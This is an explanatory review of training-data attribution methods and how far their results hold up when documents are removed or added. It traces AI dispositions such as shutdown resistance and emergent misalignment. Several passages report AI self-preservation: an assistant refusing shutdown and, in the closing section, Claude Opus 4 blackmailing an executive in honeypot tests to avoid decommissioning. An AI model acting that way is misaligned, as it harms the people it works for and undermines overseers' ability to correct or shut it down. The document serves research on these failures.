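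Three differences account for most of the gap between the estimates and the results of retraining. Retraining from scratch can settle on a different solution. The calculation includes a damping term that makes the Hessian invertible but also keeps the parameters close to their original values. And if the original model had not finished learning, further training changes it whether or not an example is removed. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the effect of retraining without an example, which people had assumed they estimated.

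An influence score describes how a finished model would change if one training document were given slightly more or less weight. It is a poor guide to whether the model would have acquired the behavior without that document, because a model trained from scratch could learn the same behavior from other documents at any point in the run.

### Tracing a refusal to be shut down

The Hessian of a large model is too big to invert directly, so Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, the approximation that Rosser and Lee later tried on fine-tuning data. They applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of the behaviors they traced was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to a shutdown, in which it explained that it enjoyed living and learning.

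For the 52-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring passage came from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert, and a third was a monologue about chronic illness. These passages shared few words with the assistant's reply, but all of them involved a wish to carry on. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages had only some words in common with the reply. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing" under their own authority.

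The larger model's list fits the suspicion that stories about AI and stories about people could each teach a model to resist shutdown. But it is weak evidence, because Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the proximal quantity from Bae and colleagues, not against retraining. They also searched only a fraction of the corpus and used only some of the model's parameters. The assistant that gave the reply had been fine-tuned, but the scores were for pretrained models, so they omit any contribution from fine-tuning data. Influence was also usually spread over many documents, so even the top three probably account for little of the behavior.

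Another limitation is that documents had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A story in which a computer begs for its life before anyone mentions switching it off might therefore score close to zero, although a human reader would think it just as relevant as one with the order reversed.

### Following the whole training run

Newer methods do not assume that training reached a minimum of the loss. A training run is a series of updates, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. Unrolled differentiation works backward through these updates, from the model's final behavior to the weight of each document at each step. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes SOURCE, a version that requires less computation because it splits the run into segments and assumes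 that the statistics of the gradients and curvature stay constant within each one.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the derivative exactly for a particular training run, with its own seed and document order. To test it, they removed random sets of training examples, retrained, and compared the actual losses with MAGIC's predictions. With 1% of the examples removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion parameters, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

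These results are impressive, but random removal is an easy test for research on dispositions. Removing a random 1% of a corpus removes only about 1% of its villain fiction. A method could predict the effects of such removals almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing all the villain fiction at once.

MAGIC also takes a lot of compute, three to five times as much as training the model for each behavior traced. If that ratio held for the pretraining runs of Tice and colleagues, tracing one behavior would take 60,000 to 100,000 H100-hours. A removal test for a single suspected body of text needs only one additional training run, so attribution uses less compute only when there are many candidates.

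The method also works only if small changes to the data have small, regular effects on the result, and many standard training procedures don't have this property. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often get it by treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the data from those first steps.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation needed to study many behaviors together. One backward pass can measure each document's influence on any weighted combination of behaviors, and they reconstruct approximate scores for each behavior from a small number of such passes. This also helps in studying dispositions, which researchers usually measure as an average over many questions. A single pass can give each document's influence on that average, as long as the score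 on each question varies smoothly with the model's parameters. The largest language model in the paper had 92 million parameters.

Methods that approximate the training path can also go wrong by assuming the wrong update rule. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers almost always train language models with AdamW, a rule for turning gradients into parameter updates, while the usual attribution formulas assume a simpler rule called SGD. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas' predictions with the actual effect of dropping one example from one update. For GPT-2, the rank correlation was 0.73 to 0.84 with the new formula and 0.37 to 0.48 with the old one. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it was 0.28 to 0.67 with the new formula and 0.16 to 0.33 with the old one.

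Even with the right formula, the error grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and with the amount of training after the example. This is a serious problem for tracing a disposition to a story from early pretraining, because trillions of tokens may follow the story.

### Fitting a formula to many retrained models

Datamodels take the opposite approach and rely on actual retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, measure the behavior of each model, and fit a linear formula:

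Behavior ≈ c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_N x_N

Here x₁ is 1 if the subset included the first document and 0 if it didn't, and so on. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that each coefficient in the best such formula is the document's average effect over random subsets. Getting those averages took around a million trained models in the original work on datamodels, so the method isn't feasible for large language models. The coefficients also describe the training method in general, not any one model it produces.

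### Scores that measure resemblance

Many scores that need less compute measure how similar a document is to the behavior. Activation-based methods compare the model's internal activity on the document with its activity on the behavior. For instance, researchers may find a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait such as evil, and rank documents by how far they push the activity in that direction.

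Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how such scores relate to influence functions. They begin by replacing the gradient of a single answer with the gradient of the trait direction, because scores for a single answer tend to favor documents with similar wording. This version still uses the Hessian. The first shortcut ignores the Hessian, and the second ignores the way a parameter change affects the model's internal activity differently on different inputs. What remains is approximately:

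Score = v · (activity on the training response − activity on the model's own response)

Here v is the trait direction, and both responses answer the same prompt. A last shortcut drops the model's own response, leaving only v · (activity on the training response). On 1,000 training examples, this shortcut took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the version with gradients and the Hessian.

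With the last shortcut, a training response may score high because it resembles what the model already writes, in which case training on it would change little. Kowal and colleagues note this weakness. The score may still be a good way to find candidates, but by itself it measures resemblance rather than effect on the model.

Text-matching methods are even further from measuring an effect. Some count shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, and others use a separate model to compare meanings. Neither kind examines the model being studied beyond its output, so if two models trained on the same corpus gave the same answer for different reasons, a text-matching method would return the same documents for both. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contributive attribution, which concerns how data shaped a behavior, from corroborative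 attribution, which finds sources that support an output. A text match alone provides only corroborative attribution.

### Why redundant documents can score near zero

Suppose that a training corpus contains 100 rogue-AI stories, and each adds 0.1 to the log-odds that a model resists shutdown (the logarithm of the chance of resisting divided by the chance of not resisting). Without any of the stories, the log-odds are −5. With all of them, the log-odds are 5, which means the model resists 99.3% of the time.

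Each story's influence on the resistance rate is less than 0.07 percentage points, because the rate is already close to its maximum. The usual prediction for a group is the sum of its members' scores. The table compares this sum with the actual fall in the rate.

| Stories removed | Predicted fall (points) | Actual fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 49.3 |
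| 100 | 6.6 | 98.7 |

The score is accurate for one story but about 15 times too low for all 100. A researcher who saw a list of these scores would probably dismiss the stories, even though the behavior depends on them almost entirely.

Saunshi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. In their example, a model gets a test case right only if it trained on more than half of a set of relevant documents. When most of these documents are usually present, removing a fixed share of them can have a larger effect than the sum of the individual effects, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number removed.

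A different measure of the behavior can solve the problem. In the example of the 100 stories, each one contributes exactly 0.1 to the log-odds, and the total of 10 matches the fall from 5 to −5. This is a good reason to trace log-odds instead of a percentage, but it works only when the documents' effects add up on that scale. If a model learns all it can from the first 20 stories, the other 80 are redundant on any scale.

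The four-document model from the derivation shows this even though its rate has no ceiling. The document with x = 2 has zero influence because the model fits it perfectly, so removing it alone changes nothing. The document with x = 6 has a predicted effect of 10 points. Removing both lowers the rate from 20% to zero, twice the sum of their predicted effects.

Datamodels are less likely to miss a document's influence when other documents have the same effect, because they sometimes leave out those other documents too. Suppose either of two documents is enough to produce a trait. Removing one from the full corpus has no effect on the trait. In random halves of the data, however, the trait always appears when the first document is present and only half the time when it is absent, so that document's coefficient is 0.5. This advantage disappears as the number of interchangeable documents grows.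 With ten, each coefficient is about 0.002.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports that the predicted effects of large, coherent groups tended to be too low, sometimes by a lot, although the predictions could still be useful. If half of a group raises a trait and the other half lowers it equally, the summed effect is zero, and a researcher may conclude that the group is irrelevant. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) proposes splitting a group's predicted effect into several components, which shows where its parts reinforce or oppose one another. It also reports that the amount of variation within a group was associated with the size of the error in the group's predicted effect.

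### How far the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model) and shared words. The study fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. Every method then scored the same 1,000 documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models.

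Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently. The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, only the word-based and embedding-based methods predicted each other's rankings with more than 65% accuracy. The pattern was similar for all seven models.

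Methods within the same family also agreed only partly. The overall rankings from simple gradient comparisons and from a method that also used the Hessian were almost uncorrelated, yet the two methods predicted each other's pairwise choices well. This may be partly because the test fits a new prediction rule for each behavior, and that rule can reverse a ranking. Two methods could then pass the test even if one ranked the most influential documents first and the other ranked them last.

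Schoenegger and Roth also read the documents that some of the methods grouped together. Word-based matches often reflected boilerplate in the prompts. Methods based on gradients, internal states and embeddings grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements about when a model's knowledge ends, although the topics were unrelated.

The study covered only fine-tuning data, and it doesn't show which rankings are right because it didn't compare them with retraining. Still, its results mean that the claim "attribution traced this behavior to these documents" is incomplete unless it names the method. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the conclusion they want. In a dispute over whether villain fiction made a model misbehave, agreement between methods from different families would be stronger evidence than a striking list from one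 method.

### What helped before may not help next

In a November 2026 position paper without new experiments, Matlin and colleagues argued against treating a document's score as a measure of its quality and giving a model more text like the documents that helped it most. A document that helped form an ability may add little once the model has that ability. Another may have contributed nothing so far because the model lacked the background to learn from it, and may become valuable later.

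Removing a document, changing its weight slightly, and replacing one mixture of training data with another are different changes, and an attribution score that estimates the effect of one doesn't carry over to the others. The value of new data depends on the model's current state, the rest of the mixture, and how much training remains.

This applies to traits as well as abilities. Suppose essays on honesty helped make a model honest early in pretraining. Adding more of them late in training might do nothing. A developer might improve the model's honesty more by adding examples of situations in which it still lies, even though such examples had no part in making it honest.

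Matlin and colleagues still think that attribution should guide pretraining. They want researchers to use it to find what makes documents useful, turn those properties into criteria for choosing data, and test the criteria on new corpora against simpler selection methods. The simpler methods would get the same total compute as the attribution approach, including the compute used for attribution itself. If the attribution-based criteria didn't outperform them, the position would fail. Matlin and colleagues also warn that an easily understood pattern in the highest-scoring documents may still be misleading, since the same scores could reflect subject matter, text structure or shared words.

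### Necessity, sufficiency and source

An influence score is closer to a test of necessity than to a test of sufficiency. It estimates how much a behavior would change if one document were removed and the rest of the corpus stayed the same. Because the estimate is linear, reversing its sign gives the predicted effect of adding a second copy of the document. That prediction doesn't test sufficiency, because the copy is added to a corpus that may already contain a lot of similar text.

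A low score doesn't rule a document out as the source. In the earlier example, where villain fiction and stories about dismissed workers were each enough to produce shutdown resistance, every document of either kind would score zero. Following the whole training run doesn't solve this, even if one kind of text came first. Suppose a model learned to resist shutdown from villain fiction and was later trained on workers' stories that would have taught it the same thing. The calculation carries a small change in the villain fiction through all the later updates. If the workers' stories make up for that change, the villain fiction scores close to zero.

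A high score can also mislead, because it may go to text that makes a disposition possible but doesn't produce it, such as technical articles that explain what a shutdown is.

Attribution lets researchers search without a prior hypothesis. Someone who set out to remove rogue-AI fiction, for example, would not have thought to remove a story about a man in a desert. But the search covers only the documents that researchers score. To save computing, Grosse and colleagues chose some of those documents because they shared words with the prompt and reply, which brings back some of the bias of text matching.

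The other advantage is that the scores can describe the model in question, as MAGIC's do. But MAGIC needs the training data and a record of the training run, so only the developer could use it on most commercial models.

Researchers can use attribution to find candidate documents and then retraining to test them. They should remove the candidates as a group, together with similar documents that scored low, because redundancy can hide the importance of both. Retraining is essential because when Rosser and Lee removed thousands of top-ranked examples, most of the behaviors barely changed.

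## Attribution results checked by adding or removing documents

An attribution score is a prediction, and researchers can test it by adding or removing the documents that rank highest. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did this for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow subject. As far as they knew, every fine-tuning dataset that causes it had been generated by a language model. They asked which pretraining text it draws on and whether human-written text could cause it too.

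### Features that control misalignment

The team fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned comparison copies on sound advice in the same fields. On open-ended questions, 17% to 35% of answers from the models trained on harmful advice were misaligned, compared with almost none from the comparison copies.

They then compared the copies' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into many thousands of features, some of which respond to a recognizable idea. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to drop its rules) were more active in the misaligned copies, while features for refusal and safety were less active.

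The team tested which features affect behavior by steering the models, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's internal activity while it writes. Of 126 candidate features, 25 made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests for an uncensored or evil persona. Steering with it gave a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with 35% from harmful advice in the same model. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction lowered the rate to about 1% in the best cases.

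The degree to which fine-tuning had amplified a feature did not predict how well steering with that feature worked. Without the steering experiments, the team would have had little basis for choosing which features to trace.

### Documents that activate the features

The makers of these models have not published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues sampled one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, from the open corpus used for Olmo 3. For each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activity.

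Many of the top documents described villains, often on fan pages about fictional characters. Others dealt with domination and coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defense. The sarcasm features picked out mocking opinion pieces on many subjects. Few of these themes involve AI. This may help explain why Tice and colleagues still found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning when they had filtered out most text about AI, because their filter would have left in most text about human villains.

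As a first check, the team fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 top-ranked documents for each of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. The top-ranked documents therefore shifted the models in the expected direction, but the team still had to test whether the shift was large enough to change behavior.

### Training on the top-ranked documents

For this test, the team chose three features and started from the top 50,000 documents for each. Language models scored each document for quality and for how much it normalized harmful behavior, and wrote a question that the document could answer. The team kept the 1,000 best question-document pairs.

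One version of the data used the human-written text as the answer, with only web debris, such as menus and share buttons, removed. For the other, GPT-4o mini wrote a new question and answer, using the document as a starting point. As a control, the team also made both versions from randomly chosen documents. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B, with 1,000 examples and the highest learning rate tested.

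| Training data | Misaligned answers (%) | Incoherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, top-ranked | 4.58 | 32.08 |
| Human-written, random | 1.67 | 37.08 |
| Synthetic, from top-ranked documents | 10.42 | 9.58 |
| Synthetic, from random documents | 3.96 | 8.75 |

No human-written set exceeded 4.58% in any of the three models tested. The synthetic pairs reached 10.42%, more than double that rate, and left the model mostly coherent, but this is still far below the 35% from harmful medical advice.

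An answer counts as misaligned only if it is also coherent, which makes the gap between human-written and synthetic text look larger than it is. Among coherent answers, about 6.7% are misaligned for the top-ranked human-written text and 11.5% for the synthetic pairs.

Whether content or form contributed more to the misalignment depends on which is changed first, although Vetter and colleagues conclude that content contributed more. Starting from random human-written text, changing the form adds 2.3 points, and then changing the content adds 6.5. In the reverse order, content adds 2.9 points and form adds 5.8. The two seem to work together, as in the earlier example where a trait needed two kinds of text, so neither has a fixed share of the effect.

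The counts are also small and come from single training runs. Across four comparisons in two models, 50 of 960 answers were misaligned after training on pairs from top-ranked documents, compared with 45 of 1,920 after training on pairs from random ones. The misalignment rate was higher with top-ranked documents in all four comparisons, but only one difference was statistically significant by itself.

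The control also has a weakness, because the top-ranked documents went through a filter that favored text normalizing harm and the 1,100 random documents did not. Some of the difference may therefore come from the filter rather than the attribution ranking. A better control would apply the same filter to random documents.

The pairs also worked in a model other than the one used to select them. Gemma 2 reached 10.83% after training on pairs made from documents that ranked highly on Gemma 3's feature, compared with at most 7.08% on pairs selected using its own features. The ranking seems to have found a kind of content that affects both models.

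### Why fine-tuning does not replay pretraining

A document can strongly activate a feature without being sufficient, in that form, to produce the behavior the feature controls. The document also may not have helped form the feature. For example, a feature that responds to villains will respond to a villain story the model never trained on. In this study, nobody knows whether the top documents were in the models' training data.

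The failure of the human-written text is equally weak evidence that such text played no part in pretraining. During pretraining, a villain's monologue is one page among billions, and the model learns to predict it as a villain's speech. In the fine-tuning test, the same monologue became the assistant's answer to a user's question. A model can learn from this that the assistant writes like a web page, which would explain much of the incoherence. Fine-tuning on the raw documents produced answers that often resembled web text.

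The finished model also already had the feature. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role and teach nothing new about villains. Synthetic answers in an assistant's voice would do this efficiently, even if the persona came from human-written stories earlier in training. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of machine-written style. Testing human-written answers on the same themes would help.

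The team acknowledges that its attribution is correlational and uses a stand-in corpus. The direct test would be to add or filter out these documents during pretraining or midtraining, but that was beyond the team's computing budget.

### Changing the data while a component forms

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did intervene during pretraining, but they studied a much narrower target, attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. One type, the induction head, continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Okafor" more likely.

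The team used four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They applied the influence calculation to the parameters of one head at a time and used the head's own function as the behavior to trace. They scored every training sample from the period when the head forms, about a million samples for the smallest model. Then they retrained with roughly the highest-scoring tenth removed or duplicated, keeping the original settings, seeds and data order. In control runs, they removed or added the same number of random samples.

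Removing the top-ranked samples delayed or weakened the induction head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. The pattern held in all four models and for a second type of head, which attends to the previous token. For induction heads, the team also added samples matched to the top-ranked ones on repeated word sequences, subject area and other properties, as a stricter control. These had less effect than the top-ranked samples.

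Many of those samples were XML, LaTeX, computer code or strings of repeated gibberish. When the team generated new text with the same patterns and added it during training, the head's score at the end of the period rose by 10–16%. In the smallest model, the score rose from 0.432 to 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues describe the removals as evidence of necessity and the additions as evidence of sufficiency. Those descriptions are right about how fast the head forms, but not about whether it forms. The models with samples removed and those with samples duplicated ended up with similar scores. The score even rose when the team ignored a random 95% of the samples in the period studied. Most ordinary text contains some repetition, so the head can form without the samples that speed up its formation the most.

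Removing the samples and testing only the finished model would have shown little effect, even though the scores were right about which samples sped up learning. The same could happen with a disposition, which is a reason to test copies of the model saved during training.

The interventions also changed the model's broader ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. This ability improved when the induction head formed sooner and worsened when the head was delayed. The team treats this as causal evidence that the head supports the ability, but concedes that hidden confounders remain possible. For example, repetitive text might separately promote the head and the ability.

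### Finding known bad examples

Researchers can build fine-tuning datasets in which they know which examples are harmful. Kowal and colleagues built four, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on each dataset and ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to an "evil" or a sycophantic trait. They then retrained after removing the highest-ranked examples and, for comparison, after removing the lowest-ranked ones.

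Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and keeping only those examples increased it. Training on the top 10–20% could make a model considerably more evil than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about ten times higher after training on the selected examples.

The scores that measure resemblance were less reliable when the training data's subject had little to do with the trait. On the mathematics data, the simplest score sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum has no visible connection to evil, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model behave worse. The gradient-based version of the method was more reliable.

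Kowal and colleagues also tried OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% is toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the simplest method ranked as safest worked best. The model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8.

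This result is encouraging for developers because the data was not built for the test. But the evil scores are all very low on a scale of 100, and a model trained on 5% of the data may stay closer to its starting point regardless of which examples it gets. The result also doesn't identify the examples responsible, because the method discarded 95% of the data.

### Unlearning as a substitute for removal

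Retraining a large model without certain documents costs too much for most researchers. Some instead use unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it gets worse at predicting chosen documents while staying good at predicting others. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used unlearning to check attribution scores for Olmo 3 7B.

They studied abilities rather than dispositions, tracing performance on four multiple-choice tests: SocialIQA, about everyday social situations; ARC-Challenge, about science; and the social-science and STEM parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They sampled 5.7 million documents from about 1.26 billion distinct ones and sorted the sample into 576 categories, each combining a topic with a format. They averaged the scores within each category because scores for single documents were too noisy.

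Customer-support text about literature had the highest influence score for SocialIQA, whereas technical documentation had the most influence on the other three tests. To check the scores, the team made the model unlearn a topic's 200 most influential documents for a given test. As a control, they made it unlearn 200 random documents from the same topic instead. They repeated this for 24 topics with three seeds each.

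| Test | Extra drop in accuracy from unlearning top-ranked documents (median, points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

On SocialIQA, where the model had started at 80.3%, the documents ranked highest by the scores clearly did more damage than random ones. The evidence for this effect is weak on MMLU STEM, and there is no clear effect on social sciences. On ARC-Challenge, the top-ranked documents did slightly less damage than random ones.

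Choosing whole topics by attribution score worked poorly for both MMLU tests. Industrial text contained the category with the highest attribution score for each test, but unlearning 2,000 documents on industrial topics changed each MMLU score by at most a tenth of the average change on the other tests.

### Why unlearning differs from never having trained on the text

The unlearning method used by Matlin and colleagues combines two gradients. One is for the text to retain and the other for the text to forget:

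Update = g_retain / |g_retain| − g_forget / |g_forget|

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this update, which lowers the loss on the retained text and raises it on the forgotten text. Dividing each gradient by its size stops either one from dominating.

Attribution and unlearning agree partly by construction. An influence score is high when a document's gradient lines up with the gradient for the test. When the two line up, a step that makes the model worse at predicting the document also tends to make it worse at the test. Both methods start from the finished model and estimate or measure the effect of changing it to fit a document less well, rather than training a model without the document from the start.

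Unlearning also removes more than the document contributed. Matlin and colleagues normally stopped unlearning when the model predicted the chosen documents as badly as the original model had predicted shuffled versions of them. A model never trained on a particular customer-support page would predict that page much better, because it would have learned English and how such pages are usually written from other text.

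Leaving 200 documents out of a corpus of more than a billion would almost certainly have no measurable effect on SocialIQA performance. The extra 1.6 points lost when the model unlearns those documents show that unlearning removes something they share with the ability, but not that the model got 1.6 points of its ability from them.

Unlearning also gives a model no chance to compensate by learning the same trait from other text, as it could if it were trained without the removed text from the start. So if a model stops resisting shutdown after unlearning villain fiction, this doesn't show that the trait depended on the fiction.

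The opposite error is also possible, because unlearning may only suppress a model's knowledge. A trait that seems to vanish after unlearning may still be present and return with later fine-tuning, as O'Brien and colleagues reported for knowledge suppressed after pretraining.

### Where attribution and intervention agree

Attribution agreed best with these tests when the target was narrow or the harmful examples were already known. Researchers can write an induction head's function as a formula, and the text from which models learn it fastest is visibly repetitive. In the mixed datasets of Kowal and colleagues, half the examples were harmful, so filtering by a ranking with many mistakes could still remove most of the cause. Rosser and Lee got a similar result when they planted bad financial advice, but their methods mostly failed on ordinary habits such as validating feelings.

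A failed test is also harder to interpret when the intervention takes place at a different stage of training from the one the scores describe. Chen and colleagues changed the same stage that their scores described. Vetter and colleagues took documents that resembled a feature formed in pretraining and tested them in fine-tuning, so a failure could come from the ranking or from the change of stage. Rosser and Lee tested fine-tuning data in fine-tuning, so a change of stage can't explain their failures.

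For a broad disposition such as shutdown resistance, the most useful check would combine parts of these designs. Researchers would rank text from the model's actual corpus, repeat pretraining without the top-ranked text and similar text, and compare checkpoints from that run with checkpoints from a run that removed an equal amount of random text. This is feasible for a model with a few hundred million parameters, but such a model may be too weak to show the disposition.

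## A disputed case: why Claude blackmailed in tests

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, was easily capable of resisting its own shutdown. In one test, a model with the goal of serving American interests handled a company's email. It learned from the emails that a man named Kyle was about to decommission it and was having an affair. In tests of this kind, Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026). *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* describes an experiment in which 16 models from various developers all blackmailed a colleague to remove a threat to their mission.

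In May 2026, Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Leistner (2026) reported in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*. This claim concerns the source of a disposition in a natural training run. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) narrowed the claimed source from internet text to science fiction.

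The evidence is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a research post Anthropic published at the same time. The post is mostly about how to stop the behavior, and its experiments give much stronger evidence about what reduces blackmail than about where it came from.

### Three hypotheses

Kutasov and colleagues began with three possible explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behavior. Other post-training, such as training in coding, might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

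Kutasov and colleagues now think gaps in Claude 4's safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, but in the blackmail test it reads and sends emails on its own. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as it expects an AI in such a story to behave, and that it "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction.

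This account contains three separate claims: safety training had a gap, pretraining filled it, and portrayals of evil AI were the part of pretraining that mattered. The experiments support the first claim best and hardly test the third, which is the one Anthropic made on X.

### What the experiments did

The table lists the main results. "Honeypots" are tests that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

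| Change | Result | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Give the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude | More misalignment | Neither; only the prompt changes |
| Add 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI | Less misalignment on honeypots | Insertion |
| Add a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, with many positive stories | Blackmail falls from 65% to 19% | Insertion |
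| Follow the added documents with reinforcement learning | The improvement persists | Neither; a check on the insertion result |
| Add 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | Honeypot misalignment falls from 22% to about 1% | Insertion, in post-training |
| Add tool definitions to safety-training tasks | Faster improvement on honeypots | Neither; the training tasks change |

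The most direct evidence of a gap in safety training comes from an experiment with tool definitions. The team took chat tasks with harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were of no use for the tasks. Training on the modified tasks improved behavior on the honeypots faster than training on the unmodified ones, which suggests that the original safety training had covered too narrow a range of situations.

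The team ran the name test on Claude Sonnet 4 in a research-sabotage scenario. The model behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, although misalignment was still quite high with the name Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behavior partly to that name. But the test doesn't show what drives the model's behavior when the name is missing. It could be a fictional AI, a human character or a habit from reinforcement learning.

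Anthropic ran a small version of its post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model to rule out post-training as the cause. The misalignment rate fell slightly and then leveled off. If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail by accident, the rate should have gone up, so this is good evidence against the first hypothesis. It is weaker evidence against the second, that the rest of post-training was the cause. Kutasov and colleagues also cite runs in which alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, but those runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. A side effect of training on difficult coding problems wouldn't have appeared in either experiment.

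### Adding good stories tests a remedy

Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories, then on a general set of chat transcripts, and compared it with a model trained without the stories. A pretrained model had written the stories when given Claude's constitution. They were clearly fictional and were not about blackmail.

Larger sets had larger effects. With more than 300 million tokens of documents about the constitution, including some fiction, the blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling as the team added more. A separate batch of about 12,000 stories showed AI characters setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

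These results show that text about well-behaved AI can reduce blackmail, even when the text has little in common with the test. They don't establish that text about badly behaved AI caused the blackmail, because Kutasov and colleagues report no run in which they removed negative portrayals of AI or added more.

We can infer little about the cause from the remedy, as a calculation with log-odds shows. The added documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, which is a drop in log-odds from 0.62 to −1.45, or about 2.07. If the behavior would have had log-odds of −4 without its original cause, then that cause contributed 4.62. Provided that effects add up on this scale, the documents would lower the rate from 65% to 19% whether the 4.62 came from stories about AI villains, stories about human blackmailers or reinforcement learning.

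The comparison model also received no substitute for the added text. A better control would have been an equal amount of fiction about kind people, or fiction with no particular theme. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the stories need to contain, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closest to the missing removal test. But its filter removed all kinds of text about AI, and it tested a small model choosing between two written actions, which is very different from an agent with access to a company's inbox.

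### Lermen's objection

In *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Simon Lermen objected to Anthropic's statement. He uses "hyperstition" to mean the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. Lermen accepts that pretraining on characters affects how models behave, and thinks some current misbehavior is likely role-play learned in pretraining. But he argues that this doesn't show Claude learned to blackmail from portrayals of evil AI in particular, because it could have learned the same behavior from a story about an upset employee who doesn't want to be fired.

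In the comments, Lermen offered two other explanations that fit Anthropic's results:

- The model had read many stories about people blackmailing each other, and the scenario was full of what writers call Chekhov's guns, details that a story introduces because they will matter later. An affair that happens to involve the man in charge of the shutdown is one. The model cast itself as the disgruntled employee and used the detail.
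- Reinforcement learning had given the model a weak drive for power, and its knowledge of the world suggested that blackmail would lead to power.

On either account, he argued, training on a mass of positive stories simply overwhelmed the original cause.

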